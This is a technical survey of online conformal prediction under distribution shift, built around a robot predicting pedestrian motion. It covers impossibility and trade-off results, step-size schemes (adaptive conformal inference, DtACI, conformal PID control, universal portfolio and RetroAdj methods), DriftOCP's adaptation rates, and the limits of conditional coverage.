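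Physical limits only partly soften this result. Suppose that nobody can move more than a metre between two steps. Srinivas (2025), in *Online Conformal Prediction with Efficiency Guarantees*, notes that a set with per-step coverage of 1 − α on arbitrary data must still fill a share 1 − α of the whole range on average. Any single distance could be certain to occur next, so the set must include each distance with probability at least 1 − α. Adding up these probabilities over all distances gives the average length. The robot's region would have to span 90 cm on average, compared with the 18 mm threshold from its calibration data. If the engineers could justify a limit of 30 cm, the average would fall to 27 cm, a reduction that no amount of past data could provide under this guarantee.

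Most methods give up the remaining premise, that a change can come at any step. If the data are independent draws from one distribution, existing methods can keep ν_t below α at all steps simultaneously with high probability. Another approach allows the distribution to change but requires importance weights, which measure how much more or less likely each case has become. Fang points out that these weights are rarely known and that errors in estimating them invalidate the guarantee. The weighted method of Barber and colleagues needs only a limit on the speed of drift, though its coverage guarantee averages over the past data. All of these assumptions also concern the outcome that has yet to arrive, so past data can make them plausible but can't confirm them at that step.

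The theorem limits what a method can guarantee, but it doesn't predict how often a method will fail on a real street, where people mostly keep doing what they were just doing. It also explains why the guarantee of adaptive conformal inference depends on the infinite region. Without that region, an adversary could repeat the same move at every step. But one isolated failure barely changes an average over many steps, and Fang goes on to prove guarantees for averages of ν_t.

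### What short intervals cost on arbitrary sequences

If per-step coverage is impossible, we could still ask for the right long-run coverage rate with reasonably small sets. Researchers who develop online methods usually prove the rate and check the size in experiments. As Srinivas describes it, they reason that a method that must miss one outcome in ten has to leave something out of its sets. The coin method meets that condition by excluding every outcome at once, so Srinivas sets out to prove bounds on size as well.

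In this framework, each outcome is a number between 0 and 1, which for the robot can be a distance in metres, and the number of steps T is known in advance. The algorithm issues one interval per step. Srinivas compares these intervals with the shortest fixed interval that contains at least a share 1 − α of all T outcomes, chosen in hindsight. The comparison covers how many times as long the algorithm's intervals are as this benchmark, a factor called μ, and how the number of misses compares with αT. A benchmark interval shorter than a set minimum, called minwidth, counts as having that minimum length. Without this rule, the range of outcomes could keep shrinking and make μ arbitrarily large for any algorithm.

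An example with a coverage target of only 50% shows why the two numbers cannot both be good. In the first half of the run, pedestrians move between 0 and 1 cm per step, with all distances equally likely. In the second half, they move either up to 1 m or only up to 0.1 mm per step, and the algorithm has no information about which it will be. If the distances grow, a fixed interval of 1 cm covers the whole first half, which is enough to meet the target. If they shrink, a fixed interval of 0.1 mm meets it by covering the whole second half.

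To reach 50% coverage overall, the algorithm must cover at least 50% of the outcomes in one half of the run. If it does so in the first half, its intervals average at least 5 mm in that half and 2.5 mm over the whole run, which is 25 times the benchmark if the distances shrink. If it covers less than 50% in the first half and the distances grow, it must cover at least 50% in the second. Its intervals must then average at least 50 cm in the second half and 25 cm over the whole run, which is again 25 times the benchmark.

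The benchmark in this example is the best fixed interval in hindsight. When the distances grow, it covers everyone who is nearly standing still and misses 99% of the people who move fast. Srinivas observes that, in general, the best interval in hindsight may cover less when outcomes are widely spread and more when they are concentrated. Even a method that was given the distribution at every step and issued the shortest interval with 90% coverage could produce longer intervals on average than the benchmark. Minimising average length under a long-run coverage target thus pushes the misses towards the unpredictable steps, where they are most dangerous for the robot.

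### Srinivas's algorithm and its limits

Because exact coverage can require very long intervals, Srinivas allows more than αT misses and asks how many more are necessary. An interval is feasible as long as it would have missed at most αT of the outcomes so far. The algorithm keeps issuing its current interval until it is no longer feasible. Then it finds the shortest feasible interval, stretches it about its centre by the factor μ, or further if it is shorter than minwidth, and continues with the result.

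The bound on length follows because the benchmark misses at most αT outcomes in the whole run. It is therefore feasible at every step, so the shortest feasible interval is never longer than the benchmark. After stretching, the length is at most μ times the larger of the benchmark's length and minwidth.

To bound the number of misses, we define a phase as the time between two replacements. During a phase the algorithm uses a single interval, which can miss at most αT + 1 outcomes before it is replaced. We then count the phases. After about 2αT steps, any two feasible intervals must overlap, because each has missed at most αT outcomes and so some outcome lies in both. At a replacement, the new shortest interval must also reach outside the old stretched one, since otherwise the old stretched interval would contain it and still be feasible. The new interval therefore extends from inside the old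 unstretched interval to beyond the stretched edge, which makes it at least (μ − 1)/2 times as long as the old unstretched one.

For μ above 3, the length grows by a constant factor at each replacement, and it has room to grow only from minwidth to 1. The number of misses is therefore at most a constant times

(log(1/minwidth)/log(μ)) × (αT + 1)

The table gives the first factor for a range of one metre, with the constants omitted.

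| Smallest length that counts | μ = 5 | μ = 10 | μ = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 cm | 2.9 | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| 1 mm | 4.3 | 3.0 | 1.5 |
| 0.1 mm | 5.7 | 4.0 | 2.0 |

If the smallest length is 1 mm and intervals can be up to ten times as long as the benchmark, the bound on misses is on the order of three times the target. This estimate omits sizable constants. With μ = 5, each replacement is only guaranteed to double the length, and there are ten doublings between 1 mm and 1 m. Counting everything in the proof gives about 13αT misses. For α = 0.1 that is more than T, so the bound guarantees nothing, and for α = 0.01 it allows a miss rate of 13%.

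A matching lower bound shows that the form of the trade-off is unavoidable. Suppose α = 0.1 and T = 1,000, and the robot meets three phases of 100 steps each, in which people move up to 1 cm, then up to 10 cm, then up to 1 m. After any of these phases, the distances may drop to at most 1 mm and stay there. If they drop after the 10 cm phase, a fixed interval of 1 cm misses outcomes only in that phase, so it misses at most 100 and meets the target. An algorithm that covered half of the 10 cm phase must have used intervals of about 5 cm or more, five times the benchmark's width.

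The same calculation applies to the other two phases, and the data seen during a phase don't show whether the drop will come. To guarantee that its longest interval stays below five times the benchmark on every sequence, the algorithm must miss more than half of each phase on average. If the distances keep growing, that adds up to over 150 misses, although the target allows only 100 in the entire run. A wider range of scales allows more phases and more misses.

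Srinivas proves the general version for randomized algorithms and for sets that are not intervals, even when the sequence is fixed in advance. The upper and lower bounds on the longest interval's length agree up to constants, but a small gap that depends on log(1/α) remains for the average length. It follows that any method whose miss rate tends to exactly α on every sequence, such as adaptive conformal inference, must issue intervals many times longer than the benchmark on some sequences.

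An algorithm that is optimal in this sense may still be unsuitable for a robot. Srinivas's algorithm starts with an interval of length zero and can keep it until it has used up the allowance of αT misses. In a one-hour run at α = 0.1, the robot could miss everybody who moved during the first six minutes.

### Why no algorithm is best for both kinds of data

On exchangeable data the trade-off disappears. The same algorithm then works without stretching (μ = 1) if an interval stays feasible while its share of misses exceeds α by at most a margin on the order of √(log T/t) at step t. With high probability the intervals are no longer than the larger of the benchmark and minwidth. Expected coverage falls short of 1 − α by an amount on the order of √(log T/T), which is about the error that even independent draws from one distribution would cause.

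Srinivas proves that no single algorithm can do this on exchangeable data and also keep the best possible trade-off on all other data. Suppose again that T = 1,000 and α = 0.1, and that the first 200 outcomes are widely spread. If the remaining 800 come from the same distribution, the right interval misses about 10% of them. But if the remaining 800 all take one small value, the benchmark can cover those and use all 100 of its allowed misses on the first 200 steps. It then needs to cover only half of the early outcomes, and for some distributions an interval that covers half is far shorter than one that covers 90%.

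An algorithm guaranteed to produce short intervals on every sequence has to allow for this second possibility. Its miss rate must be allowed to reach about 50% at step 200 and 20% at step 500, falling to 10% only at the end. In general, the rate at step t is about αT/t. The rates from step 100 to step 1,000 add up to about αT × ln(1/α), or 230 misses, compared with a target of 100. The lower bound has this form with a smaller constant, provided that minwidth is small enough to leave room for intervals of very different lengths. The cautious algorithm for arbitrary sequences matches this bound up to constants and a term for sampling error. Srinivas leaves open whether such an algorithm must also produce longer intervals than necessary when the data are exchangeable.

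Ordinary online learning has no such conflict. In the standard problem, an algorithm chooses among n experts at each step and tries to match the loss of the best one in hindsight. Over T steps, its average extra loss is on the order of √(log n/T) on arbitrary sequences, the same rate as for independent draws, so protection against an adversary adds almost nothing to the loss. If each prediction interval were treated as an expert that incurs a loss whenever it misses, the interval from 0 to 1 would always win because it never misses. The problem is therefore nontrivial only when the algorithm minimises length subject to a limit on misses. An expert that does well now can only help the total loss, but an interval that covers well now may add length to cover outcomes that the benchmark would miss.

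## Choosing how fast the sets adapt after a change

Srinivas showed that no single algorithm can be optimal on both exchangeable and arbitrary data. Choosing a step size involves a milder form of this conflict. A large step restores coverage soon after a change but also keeps the threshold moving when nothing has changed.

Suppose the robot's errors follow an exponential distribution with a mean of 8 mm, so a threshold of about 18 mm gives 90% coverage. Near this value, raising the threshold by 1 mm adds 1.25 percentage points of coverage. With a step size of 10 mm, each update closes on average an eighth of any small gap between the threshold and this value, so the gap halves in about five steps. But random hits and misses also move the threshold, so per-step coverage varies around 90% with a standard deviation of about 8 points. A step size of 1 mm reduces this standard deviation to about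 2 points, but the gap takes 55 steps to halve.

### Constant and decaying steps

Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that with a constant step size, per-step coverage never stops varying, even on independent draws from one distribution. If the scores lie between 0 and B, the model is fixed, and α is rational, then with probability 1 per-step coverage equals 0 infinitely often and 1 infinitely often. If the model keeps learning from the data, coverage still comes arbitrarily close to both values again and again.

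The proof uses a run of misses long enough to raise the threshold from its lowest possible value past B. While coverage stays below 1 − ε, each step has a probability of at least ε of being a miss, so each block of that length has a fixed positive chance of consisting entirely of misses. Coverage must therefore exceed 1 − ε infinitely often, however small ε is. A similar argument works for coverage near 0.

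Events that happen "infinitely often" can still be very rare. At a step size of 10 mm, the robot's threshold would need at least 110 misses, with few covered steps in between, to climb from 18 mm to one metre, and no robot will run long enough for that to happen. Zero coverage is more realistic because the threshold has to fall only 18 mm. After a typical miss, the probability that an unbroken run of covered steps takes it to zero is about 1 in 45,000. At 3,600 misses an hour, the region vanishes for a single step about once every twelve hours. The everyday variation of 8 points matters more than either extreme.

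Shrinking steps remove this variation if their sum is infinite, so that the threshold can move any distance, and the sum of their squares is finite, so that the accumulated noise settles. Steps of the form c × t^(−1/2−ε), with ε between 0 and 1/2, meet both conditions. If the data are independent draws from one distribution and the scores have a unique 1 − α quantile, the threshold converges to that quantile with probability 1. If the scores also have a continuous distribution, per-step coverage converges to 1 − α. The same holds for a model that learns online if the distribution of its scores converges.

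The method also keeps a guarantee on arbitrary sequences. For any positive steps that never increase, and any starting threshold between 0 and B,

|m_T/T − α| ≤ (B + η_1)/(η_T T)

where m_T is again the number of misses. With steps proportional to t^(−1/2−ε), the right side shrinks like T^(−1/2+ε). The choice of ε therefore involves a trade-off of its own. If the score density is bounded away from zero near the right threshold, the expected squared error of the threshold is at most a constant times t^(−1/2−ε). A larger ε improves this rate but weakens the guarantee for arbitrary data.

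For the robot, the guarantee for arbitrary data becomes much weaker. If no error exceeds a metre, the initial step size is 100 mm, and ε is 0.1, the bound after an hour (36,000 time steps) only guarantees a miss rate within 17 percentage points of the target. With a constant step size of 10 mm, it guarantees a miss rate within 0.3 points.

Angelopoulos and colleagues compared a constant step of 0.05 with steps of t^(−0.6) on electricity demand in New South Wales and on a shuffled set of photographs. They used held-out data to estimate coverage at each step. It stayed close to 90% on both datasets with decaying steps, even though electricity demand drifts, but kept fluctuating with the constant step. Both methods had the right long-run coverage despite this difference. Part of the difference comes from the size of the steps, because the decaying steps fell below 0.05 after about 150 steps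 and were 20 times smaller than the constant step by the end of the electricity series. A smaller constant step would also have given steadier coverage.

### When the change comes late

With decaying steps, the sets adapt more slowly the later a change happens. After an hour, the robot's step has shrunk from 100 mm to less than 0.2 mm. Suppose the robot then turns from a quiet park into a playground where the threshold needs to be 50 mm higher. If every error exceeds the threshold until it has risen that far, the robot misses 300 times in a row, over 30 seconds. In the first second of the run, two misses would have been enough. With a constant step of 10 mm, the same adjustment takes six misses whenever the change happens.

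One remedy is to let the step grow again when the data seem to have changed. Angelopoulos and colleagues extend their guarantee to any sequence of positive steps. The difference between the miss rate and α is then at most

(B + η_max)/T × (1/η_1 + Σ |1/η_t − 1/η_{t−1}|)

where the sum runs from step 2 to step T. If the step increases N times and never falls below η_min, the second factor is at most (2N + 1)/η_min. Occasional resets therefore preserve long-run coverage, as long as N/η_min grows more slowly than T.

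They also tested a rule that triggers a reset after ten misses in a row or 30 covered outcomes in a row. In a simulation whose scores jumped upwards every 1,000 steps, thresholds with resets caught up faster than those with plain decay, especially after the later jumps. But chance alone can also trigger a reset. At 90% coverage, a run of 30 covered outcomes occurs about once every 226 steps on average even if nothing has changed, so the robot would reset about every 23 seconds. The convergence theorem does not apply to a method that resets so often.

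### Running several step sizes at once

Another approach avoids choosing one step size by running several copies of adaptive conformal inference in parallel, each with its own γ, and giving more weight to the copies that have performed well. It scores each copy by the pinball loss between the copy's working level and the largest level at which the set would still have contained the outcome.

AgACI, which Zaffran and colleagues introduced in 2022, weights each copy by its loss since the first step. *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts* criticises this choice because old losses count as much as recent ones, and proposes an alternative called DtACI, for dynamically-tuned adaptive conformal inference. After each outcome, DtACI performs three operations:

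1. It multiplies the weight of each copy by exp(−η × loss), where η here is a learning rate for the weights.
2. It takes a small share σ of the total weight and divides it equally among the k copies.
3. It updates the working level of each copy by the usual rule, with that copy's own step size.

To build the next set, the method picks one copy's working level at random, with probability proportional to that copy's weight. Some implementations use the weighted average of the levels instead.

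The second operation keeps each copy's share of the weight in DtACI from falling below σ/k, which helps a fast copy regain weight after a long calm. Suppose that a slow copy loses 0.001 less per step than a fast one for 10,000 steps, then 0.1 more per step after an abrupt change. If the weights depended only on cumulative losses, the fast copy would need 100 steps to match the slow copy's weight, or 1,000 if the calm had lasted ten times as long. Under DtACI with two copies, σ = 0.001 and η = 2.7, it needs at most 28 steps, however long the calm lasted.

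DtACI has provably small regret over every time interval of a chosen length, and its local coverage error has a bound that depends on how fast the ideal working level moves. *Online Conformal Inference with Retrospective Adjustment for Faster Adaptation to Distribution Shift* (Jun and Ohn, 2026) states that DtACI's expected long-run miss rate tends to α if η and σ shrink to zero, but the weights then respond more and more slowly.

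Strongly adaptive methods start a new copy at every step. *Improved Online Conformal Prediction via Strongly Adaptive Online Learning* sets each copy's lifetime to a fixed multiple of the largest power of two that divides its starting step. If the multiple is 8, a copy from an odd-numbered step lasts 8 steps and one from step 1,024 lasts 8,192. After an hour the robot would be running fewer than 60 copies, and some of them would always be new enough to have no data from before a recent change. This design controls regret on every interval, but it requires a known upper limit on the scores. Its coverage guarantee also needs a condition on how smoothly the weights change.

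Each copy divides its step size by the square root of the sum of all squared slopes so far, a rule known as scale-free gradient descent. Since the slopes are either α or α − 1, the steps shrink roughly like 1/√t, so a single copy is another method with decaying steps. Jun and Ohn prove a coverage bound for a version that adjusts the working level. At α = 0.1, the bound falls below 1 only after more than 10^15 steps, so it provides no guarantee for the robot.

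Angelopoulos and colleagues compared DtACI with three threshold methods at a target coverage of 90%, using 3,000 series from M4, a large collection of real-world time series.

| Method | Coverage | Variance of threshold relative to scores | Share of infinite sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant step | 90.2% | 1.58 | 1.1% |
| Decaying steps | 90.0% | 1.32 | 0.7% |
| Decaying steps with resets | 88.5% | 1.14 | 0.5% |
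| DtACI | 89.5% | 4.11 | 3.7% |

Plain decay kept its coverage, and its threshold was steadier than with a constant step. Resets made the threshold steadier still but lowered coverage by 1.5 points, so the table does not show that they are an improvement. DtACI had the most variable threshold and the most infinite sets. Its fast copies may be one reason. In a copy with γ = 0.128, a single miss moves a working level of 0.1 below zero, which makes the next set infinite. The results are averages over whole series, so they don't measure how each method behaved just after a change.

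### Feedback control

Engineers have long faced the same trade-off in thermostats and cruise control. Their standard solution, the PID controller, adds together a proportional response to the current error, an integral response to the accumulated error, and a derivative response that anticipates the next one. Angelopoulos, Candès and Tibshirani adapted it to prediction sets in 2023, in *Conformal PID Control for Time Series Prediction*. The first two parts, as *Online Conformal Prediction via Universal Portfolio Algorithms* describes them, give

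q_{t+1} = q_t + η(err_t − α) + r(E_t)

where E_t is the number of misses so far in excess of the target and r is an increasing function with r(0) = 0. Without r, this is the ordinary threshold update. A common choice for η is a tenth of the largest recent score, so that the steps grow and shrink with the errors.

Outside the school, the robot missed one step in five because the threshold had to rise by 1 mm per step and only extra misses could raise it. The integral term corrects this. Excess misses accumulate until r(E_t) reaches 1 mm, after which the term supplies the whole rise and the miss rate returns to 10% on average.

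The function r also guarantees a bound on misses if it becomes infinite when E_t reaches some limit h. The next set is then infinite and cannot miss, so the number of misses never exceeds αT by more than h + 1. The usual choice is a tangent function whose limit grows in proportion to T/log T. The bound on the excess miss rate then shrinks only like 1/log T, much more slowly than for the ordinary update, although a smaller constant of proportionality tightens it. As with adaptive conformal inference, the guarantee depends on allowing infinite sets.

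The method uses a second model to forecast the next score, in place of a literal derivative term. The threshold then has to allow only for the forecast's error. Outside the school, a forecaster that recognised the trend would enlarge the region by 1 mm a step without waiting for misses. The forecaster can help only with changes that past data make predictable, such as the daily cycle of electricity demand, so it would not help with the first child who runs into the road.

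### Thresholds without a step size

*Online Conformal Prediction via Universal Portfolio Algorithms* derives a method without a step size from a problem in investment. Imagine two shares, one that pays out when a set misses and one that pays out when it covers. An investor starts with wealth W_0 = 1 and puts a fraction λ_t into the first. If N_{t−1} is the number of misses before step t, the method sets

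λ_t = (N_{t−1} + 1/2)/t

q_t = W_{t−1}(λ_t − α)/(α(1 − α))

After a miss, the method multiplies the wealth by λ_t/α, and after a covered outcome, by (1 − λ_t)/(1 − α). The fraction λ_t is roughly the miss rate so far. If λ_t is above α, the threshold is positive and grows with the wealth. If λ_t is below α, the threshold is negative, so the set is empty and a miss is certain.

Because the wealth changes by multiplication, the threshold can move a long way in a few steps. Outside the school, with α = 0.1 and errors measured in millimetres, the first five thresholds are about 4, 36, 6, 41 and 13 mm, and the sets alternately miss and cover. The user doesn't have to choose a step size, but the unit of the scores affects the early thresholds. The starting wealth is in that unit, so with errors in metres the first threshold would be 4.4 metres instead of 4.4 mm.

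The coverage guarantee follows from a limit on the wealth. If the miss rate stayed away from α, the investor could profit from the pattern and the wealth would grow exponentially. But the investor gains only when a set misses at a positive threshold, and that threshold is then smaller than the score. The wealth therefore cannot exceed 1 plus 1 − α times the sum of all scores. If every score is at most D, it follows that

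|m_T/T − α| ≤ e_T + √(2α(1 − α)e_T)

where e_T = [ln(1 + (1 − α)D(T + 1)) + ½ ln(π(T + 1))]/T. For the robot, with D = 1,000 mm, this is 1.1 points after an hour, between the 0.3 points for a constant step and the 17 for decaying steps. A similar bound holds if the scores grow as fast as any fixed power of t, and the method need not know D. For independent scores from one distribution, the paper also links low regret to the right threshold, but only for the average of the thresholds over time.

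The same paper compares this method with others on American Express's share price from 2008 to 2018, with a coverage target of 95%. An earlier betting method by Podkopaev and colleagues, labelled KT after Krichevsky and Trofimov, treats hits and misses symmetrically.

| Method | Coverage | Longest run of misses | Average width | Median width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Universal portfolio | 93.2% | 4 | 14.8 | 11.5 |
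| KT | 92.0% | 15 | 16.9 | 12.9 |
| DtACI | 95.6% | 6 | infinite | 12.6 |
| Scale-free gradient descent, tuned | 94.8% | 3 | 16.4 | 13.8 |
| Proportional control, tuned | 94.2% | 7 | 16.8 | 13.1 |
| Proportional and integral control, tuned | 94.1% | 5 | 16.1 | 13.2 |

The universal portfolio method had the narrowest intervals, but it fell almost two points short of its coverage target, and it did so on all five real datasets. When the researchers varied the target and compared methods at equal realised coverage, it still had the smallest average width on this series. On two synthetic series, where the portfolio method covered about 95%, a tuned proportional controller produced slightly narrower intervals on average. The controller had an advantage because the researchers chose its step size after seeing the results.

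Not having to choose a step size is a large benefit. The best step size for scale-free gradient descent ranged from 1 to 100 across the datasets, and at 0.01 its coverage on the American Express series fell to nearly zero. Methods without a step size are useful more because they avoid such failures than because they outperform well-tuned methods.

The methods differ more clearly in local coverage than in average coverage. Over 100-day windows, KT's coverage fell below 75% in 2009 and 2015. The universal portfolio method had no such swings, yet its overall coverage was only about one percentage point higher. DtACI met the target with a reasonable median width, but more than 5% of its intervals were infinite. An infinite interval would force a robot to stop if it brakes whenever its prediction region meets its path.

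### Recomputing old errors

All these methods change the threshold or the working level but leave past errors as they were, and those errors can become outdated after a change. Suppose the robot enters a street where people walk differently. Its model makes large errors at first and then learns. The large errors stay in the calibration set and keep the regions wide, even though the current model would no longer make them.

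Jun and Ohn recompute the whole calibration set at every step. Their method, RetroAdj, fits a regression to the most recent cases, 250 in their experiments. For each of these cases it calculates the error that the model would have made if it had been fitted to all the others. Normally this would require 250 further fits. For kernel ridge regression and similar methods, whose predictions are weighted sums of past outcomes, a formula gives the same answer from a single fit:

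error without case i = (y_i − prediction for case i)/(1 − S_ii)

Here S_ii is the weight of outcome i in the model's prediction for case i. If the ordinary error is 8 mm and the weight is 0.2, the error when the model is fitted without that case is 10 mm. RetroAdj builds the interval from these errors and the matching predictions, and sets the working level with adaptive conformal inference or one of its variants. An update took 1.4 milliseconds on a desktop computer, compared with 2.9 seconds for repeated fitting, so the robot could run it ten times a second.

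The long-run guarantee still holds with the basic update, because recomputing the errors does not change the rule for the working level. The faster recovery has not been proved, and the evidence for it comes from experiments. In two simulations of 1,000 steps each, Jun and Ohn changed the relation between features and outcome after step 250. The first relation was linear with ten features, and the second was a curved bump with three. The table gives averages over 50 runs with a 90% target and the basic update for the working level. The other four methods only add new errors to the calibration set.

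| Method | Coverage, linear | Width, linear | Coverage, curved | Width, curved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RetroAdj | 90.5% | 2.89 | 90.3% | 2.13 |
| Kernel ridge regression | 95.5% | 4.13 | 93.7% | 2.63 |
| Adaptive model rules | 95.8% | 3.86 | 91.6% | 2.75 |
| Mondrian forest | 92.5% | 5.29 | 93.2% | 2.54 |
| Model tree with drift detection | 91.4% | 6.27 | 91.5% | 2.81 |

The comparison with ordinary kernel ridge regression isolates the effect of recomputing, because both methods use the same kind of model. RetroAdj's intervals were 30% narrower in the linear case and 19% narrower in the curved one. Part of the difference is due to the ordinary version's excess coverage. If the errors were normally distributed, raising coverage from 90.5% to 95.5% would widen the intervals by about 20%, roughly half of the gap in the linear case. However, the outdated errors cause this excess coverage.

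With DtACI setting the level, RetroAdj kept local coverage, measured over 250 steps, near 90% after the change, while coverage for the other methods moved away from 90%. A 250-step window is too long to show coverage in the first few steps after the change. No recomputation can help in those steps, because there is not yet any data from the new relation.

RetroAdj works only with models that allow the shortcut, which excludes most neural networks. It also partly replaces the choice of a step size with the choice of a window. In the linear simulation, short windows pushed coverage away from the target, and long ones kept outdated cases and widened the intervals.

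### What independent data allow

If the data have some structure, we can say how fast any method can adapt. Liang and colleagues assume that the data are independent but that their distribution may drift or change at unknown times. They also assume that the model was trained on separate data and that the scores have continuous distributions. They aim to keep the sum of the per-step coverage gaps small.

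Their algorithm, DriftOCP, keeps its threshold fixed for a while instead of moving it after every outcome. It divides time into rounds of 3, 9, 27 steps and so on, and in each round it uses the 1 − α quantile of the scores from the round before. After every outcome it also tests for a change. For each stretch of n steps that lies within the current round and ends now, it computes

|number covered − (1 − α)n|/√n

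If any of these values exceeds a limit σ, the algorithm declares a change and starts again with a round of three steps. It has to check every starting point because opposite errors can cancel. If the robot's regions are too large for a minute and then too small for a minute, coverage since the start of the round may look right even though coverage over the last minute is too low.

In their experiments, Liang and colleagues set σ to 4. At α = 0.1, the test then responds after 20 misses in a row, which takes the robot two seconds. The test needs more than 1,600 covered outcomes in a row to detect that the regions are too large. The theorem requires a much larger σ, 24√(ln(4τ)), where τ is the step at which the round began. For a round that begins after an hour, the test would respond only after about 8,400 misses in a row, or 14 minutes. The proof therefore establishes how errors grow with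 time but does not provide a usable value for σ.

With N abrupt changes, the expected sum of gaps over T steps grows no faster than √((N + 1)T), up to logarithmic factors. Estimation error explains this rate. A threshold estimated from m scores has a coverage error of about 1/√m, so over a stable period of length L, the errors add up to about √L as data accumulate. For N + 1 periods of equal length T/(N + 1), the total is about √((N + 1)T).

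For gradual drift, the bound depends on the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance between two score distributions. This is the largest difference, over all thresholds, between the probabilities that they assign to scores at or below the threshold. Let KS be the sum of these distances between consecutive steps. The expected sum of gaps then grows at most like

√T + KS^(1/3) × T^(2/3)

again apart from logarithmic factors. If the distribution drifts by δ per step, the last m scores give an error of about 1/√m from chance and mδ from age. The two balance when m is δ^(−2/3), which leaves an average gap of about δ^(1/3). Suppose the distances between the robot's score distributions add up to 1 over an hour. The best window is then about 1,100 steps, just under two minutes, and the average gap is about 3 points, constants aside. To bring the gap down to 1 point, the drift would have to be 27 times slower.

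Liang and colleagues prove lower bounds that match both rates up to logarithmic factors. The bounds hold for any method, including randomised ones, that sets a threshold from past scores. No choice of step size or window can improve on the rates by more than logarithmic factors in the worst case, because a small enough recent change looks the same as chance variation.

These rates still concern a sum over time. If the robot misses at every step for two seconds after an abrupt change, those 20 steps add about 18 to the sum of gaps. Spread over an hour, that is 0.05 percentage points per step. The average gap can therefore be close to zero even if the robot has a burst of misses just when the street becomes more dangerous.

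In simulations of 10,000 time steps with a 90% coverage target, Liang and colleagues compared DriftOCP with threshold updates using constant or decaying step sizes. The data had sudden jumps in noise, a steadily growing bias, slowly growing noise, or no change. The best step size differed between cases. Large constant step sizes did badly on stable data, and small or decaying ones adapted slowly after the jumps. DriftOCP accumulated gaps about as slowly as the best step size chosen in hindsight for each case.

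A second version of the algorithm updates the model online. Its guarantees are similar if replacing one training case changes the model's predictions only slightly, but they use the total variation distance between data distributions instead of KS. In simulations with abrupt shifts in the features, this version had the narrowest intervals and local coverage close to 90% over windows of 100 steps. A model trained once, on 100 cases, gave wider intervals and less stable coverage after the shifts, even with the same drift test. The model's learning speed can therefore matter as much as the threshold's.

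The lower bound for this version applies only to sets made of a limited number of intervals, because without that limit a set can have nearly perfect per-step coverage without using any data. For example, we could divide the range of possible outcomes into very thin slices and include the first 90% of each. The resulting set contains close to 90% of the probability for any distribution with a reasonably smooth density. But it gives the robot no information about where the pedestrian will step, so per-step coverage alone does not make a set useful.

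Independence is a strong assumption for a robot that observes the same pedestrian ten times a second. *Online Conformal Prediction via Online Optimization* (Areces, Mohri and colleagues, 2025) allows dependent data but assumes that the right threshold, given the past, is a linear function of past data. Per-step coverage then converges to its target if the step sizes decay at a suitable rate. However, *Online Conformal Prediction via Universal Portfolio Algorithms* points out that faster decay improves efficiency on such data but makes the coverage bound for arbitrary sequences too loose to guarantee anything.

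## Coverage within groups of cases

Suppose it rains on 5% of the robot's steps, and the regions cover only half of the outcomes on those steps. If they cover 92.1% of the outcomes in dry weather, coverage over all steps is

0.05 × 50% + 0.95 × 92.1% = 90%

In an hour, the robot misses 900 times in 1,800 wet steps and 2,700 times in 34,200 dry ones. The overall miss rate is exactly on target, so it doesn't reveal that the robot misses on half of the wet steps.

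When groups do not overlap and the data are exchangeable, calibrating each group separately guarantees coverage within each group. In *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors*, Vovk (2012) compares each new case only with calibration cases of the same category, so the rank argument holds within each category. Vovk tested this on a spam filter with a target miss rate of 5% and 999 calibration messages. Ordinary split conformal prediction missed 3.6% of the genuine emails and 9.1% of the spam, averaged over eight runs. With separate calibration, both rates were about 5.1%.

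The robot can keep separate online thresholds for rain and dry weather, and update each only on steps in that weather. With a step size of 10 mm and errors of at most a metre, the earlier limit applies to each threshold, so its number of misses stays within 101 of the target. This puts the miss rate in rain within 5.6 percentage points of the target after an hour. If the errors are exponential in both kinds of weather and the common threshold was 18 mm, the robot needs about 60 mm in rain and 16 mm otherwise, and the average threshold over all steps hardly changes.

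Separate thresholds become impractical when there are many features. Ten yes-or-no features have 1,024 combinations, and an hour of driving provides about 35 steps for each.

### Why no method covers at every feature value

The strictest requirement would be 90% coverage at every value of the features, such as for a pedestrian at a particular speed and distance in particular light. Without further assumptions, only uninformative sets can guarantee this, even for independent draws from one distribution. Vovk proves this, as do Lei and Wasserman (2012) in *Distribution Free Prediction Bands*. In Vovk's version, if the outcome is a number, the set must have infinite length with probability at least 1 − α at almost every feature value that has probability zero on its own. If the outcome is one of a list of labels, each label must be in the set with probability at least 1 − α. With nine types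 of colon tissue and α = 0.1, the set would contain at least 8.1 types on average.

The proof is by contradiction. Suppose a method met the requirement at α = 0.1 but issued sets shorter than a metre 15% of the time for features in some range. Because no single feature value has positive probability, we can shrink the range until a new case has a one-in-a-million chance of falling in it. A calibration set of 1,000 cases then has at most a 0.1% chance of containing any case from that range.

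If the distribution now changes only inside the range, so that outcomes there spread evenly over a kilometre, the calibration data look almost exactly as before. The method therefore still issues sets shorter than a metre in the range at least 14.9% of the time. Each of these sets covers at most a thousandth of the kilometre, so nearly all of them miss, and the miss rate in the range is above 14%, which contradicts the requirement. Fang's theorem uses the same idea, but the unseen change comes at the next step instead of in an unexplored range of features.

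The condition on single feature values is essential. If the robot's only feature were whether the road is wet, each value would recur, and the robot could calibrate on past cases with the same value. Digital sensors round their readings, so strictly speaking every combination of features that a robot can record has positive probability, but this doesn't help if most combinations never occur in the calibration data.

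Lei and Wasserman construct prediction sets whose coverage at each feature value approaches the target as data accumulate, provided the distribution is sufficiently smooth. With a finite sample, their method guarantees coverage only within each cell of a partition of the feature space.

### How many groups are too many

A weaker requirement, considered in *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019), is coverage of at least 1 − α in every group that contains at least a share δ of all cases, however the group is defined. A simple way to achieve this is to raise marginal coverage to 1 − αδ. Misses then make up at most αδ of all cases, so even if they all fell in one group with a share δ of all cases, they would make up at most a share α of that group.

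With α = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, this means 99.5% coverage overall. If the robot's errors are exponential with a mean of 8 mm regardless of the features, the threshold rises from 18 mm to 42 mm. Barber and colleagues prove that when the features are continuous, no method that protects every group of a given size can have an essentially shorter expected length than this crude solution.

The alternative is to protect only a limited collection of groups. Barber and colleagues measure the richness of a collection by its VC dimension, the largest number of points that its groups can divide in every possible way. With n calibration cases, if a slightly stronger version of this dimension is at least 2n + 2, protecting the collection requires intervals as wide as protecting all groups does. If the VC dimension is well below δn/log²n, their method gives nearly the same intervals as it would if the distribution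 were known. For n = 36,000 and δ = 0.05, this limit is about 16, ignoring constants. For comparison, the collection of all balls in a space with five features has dimension 6.

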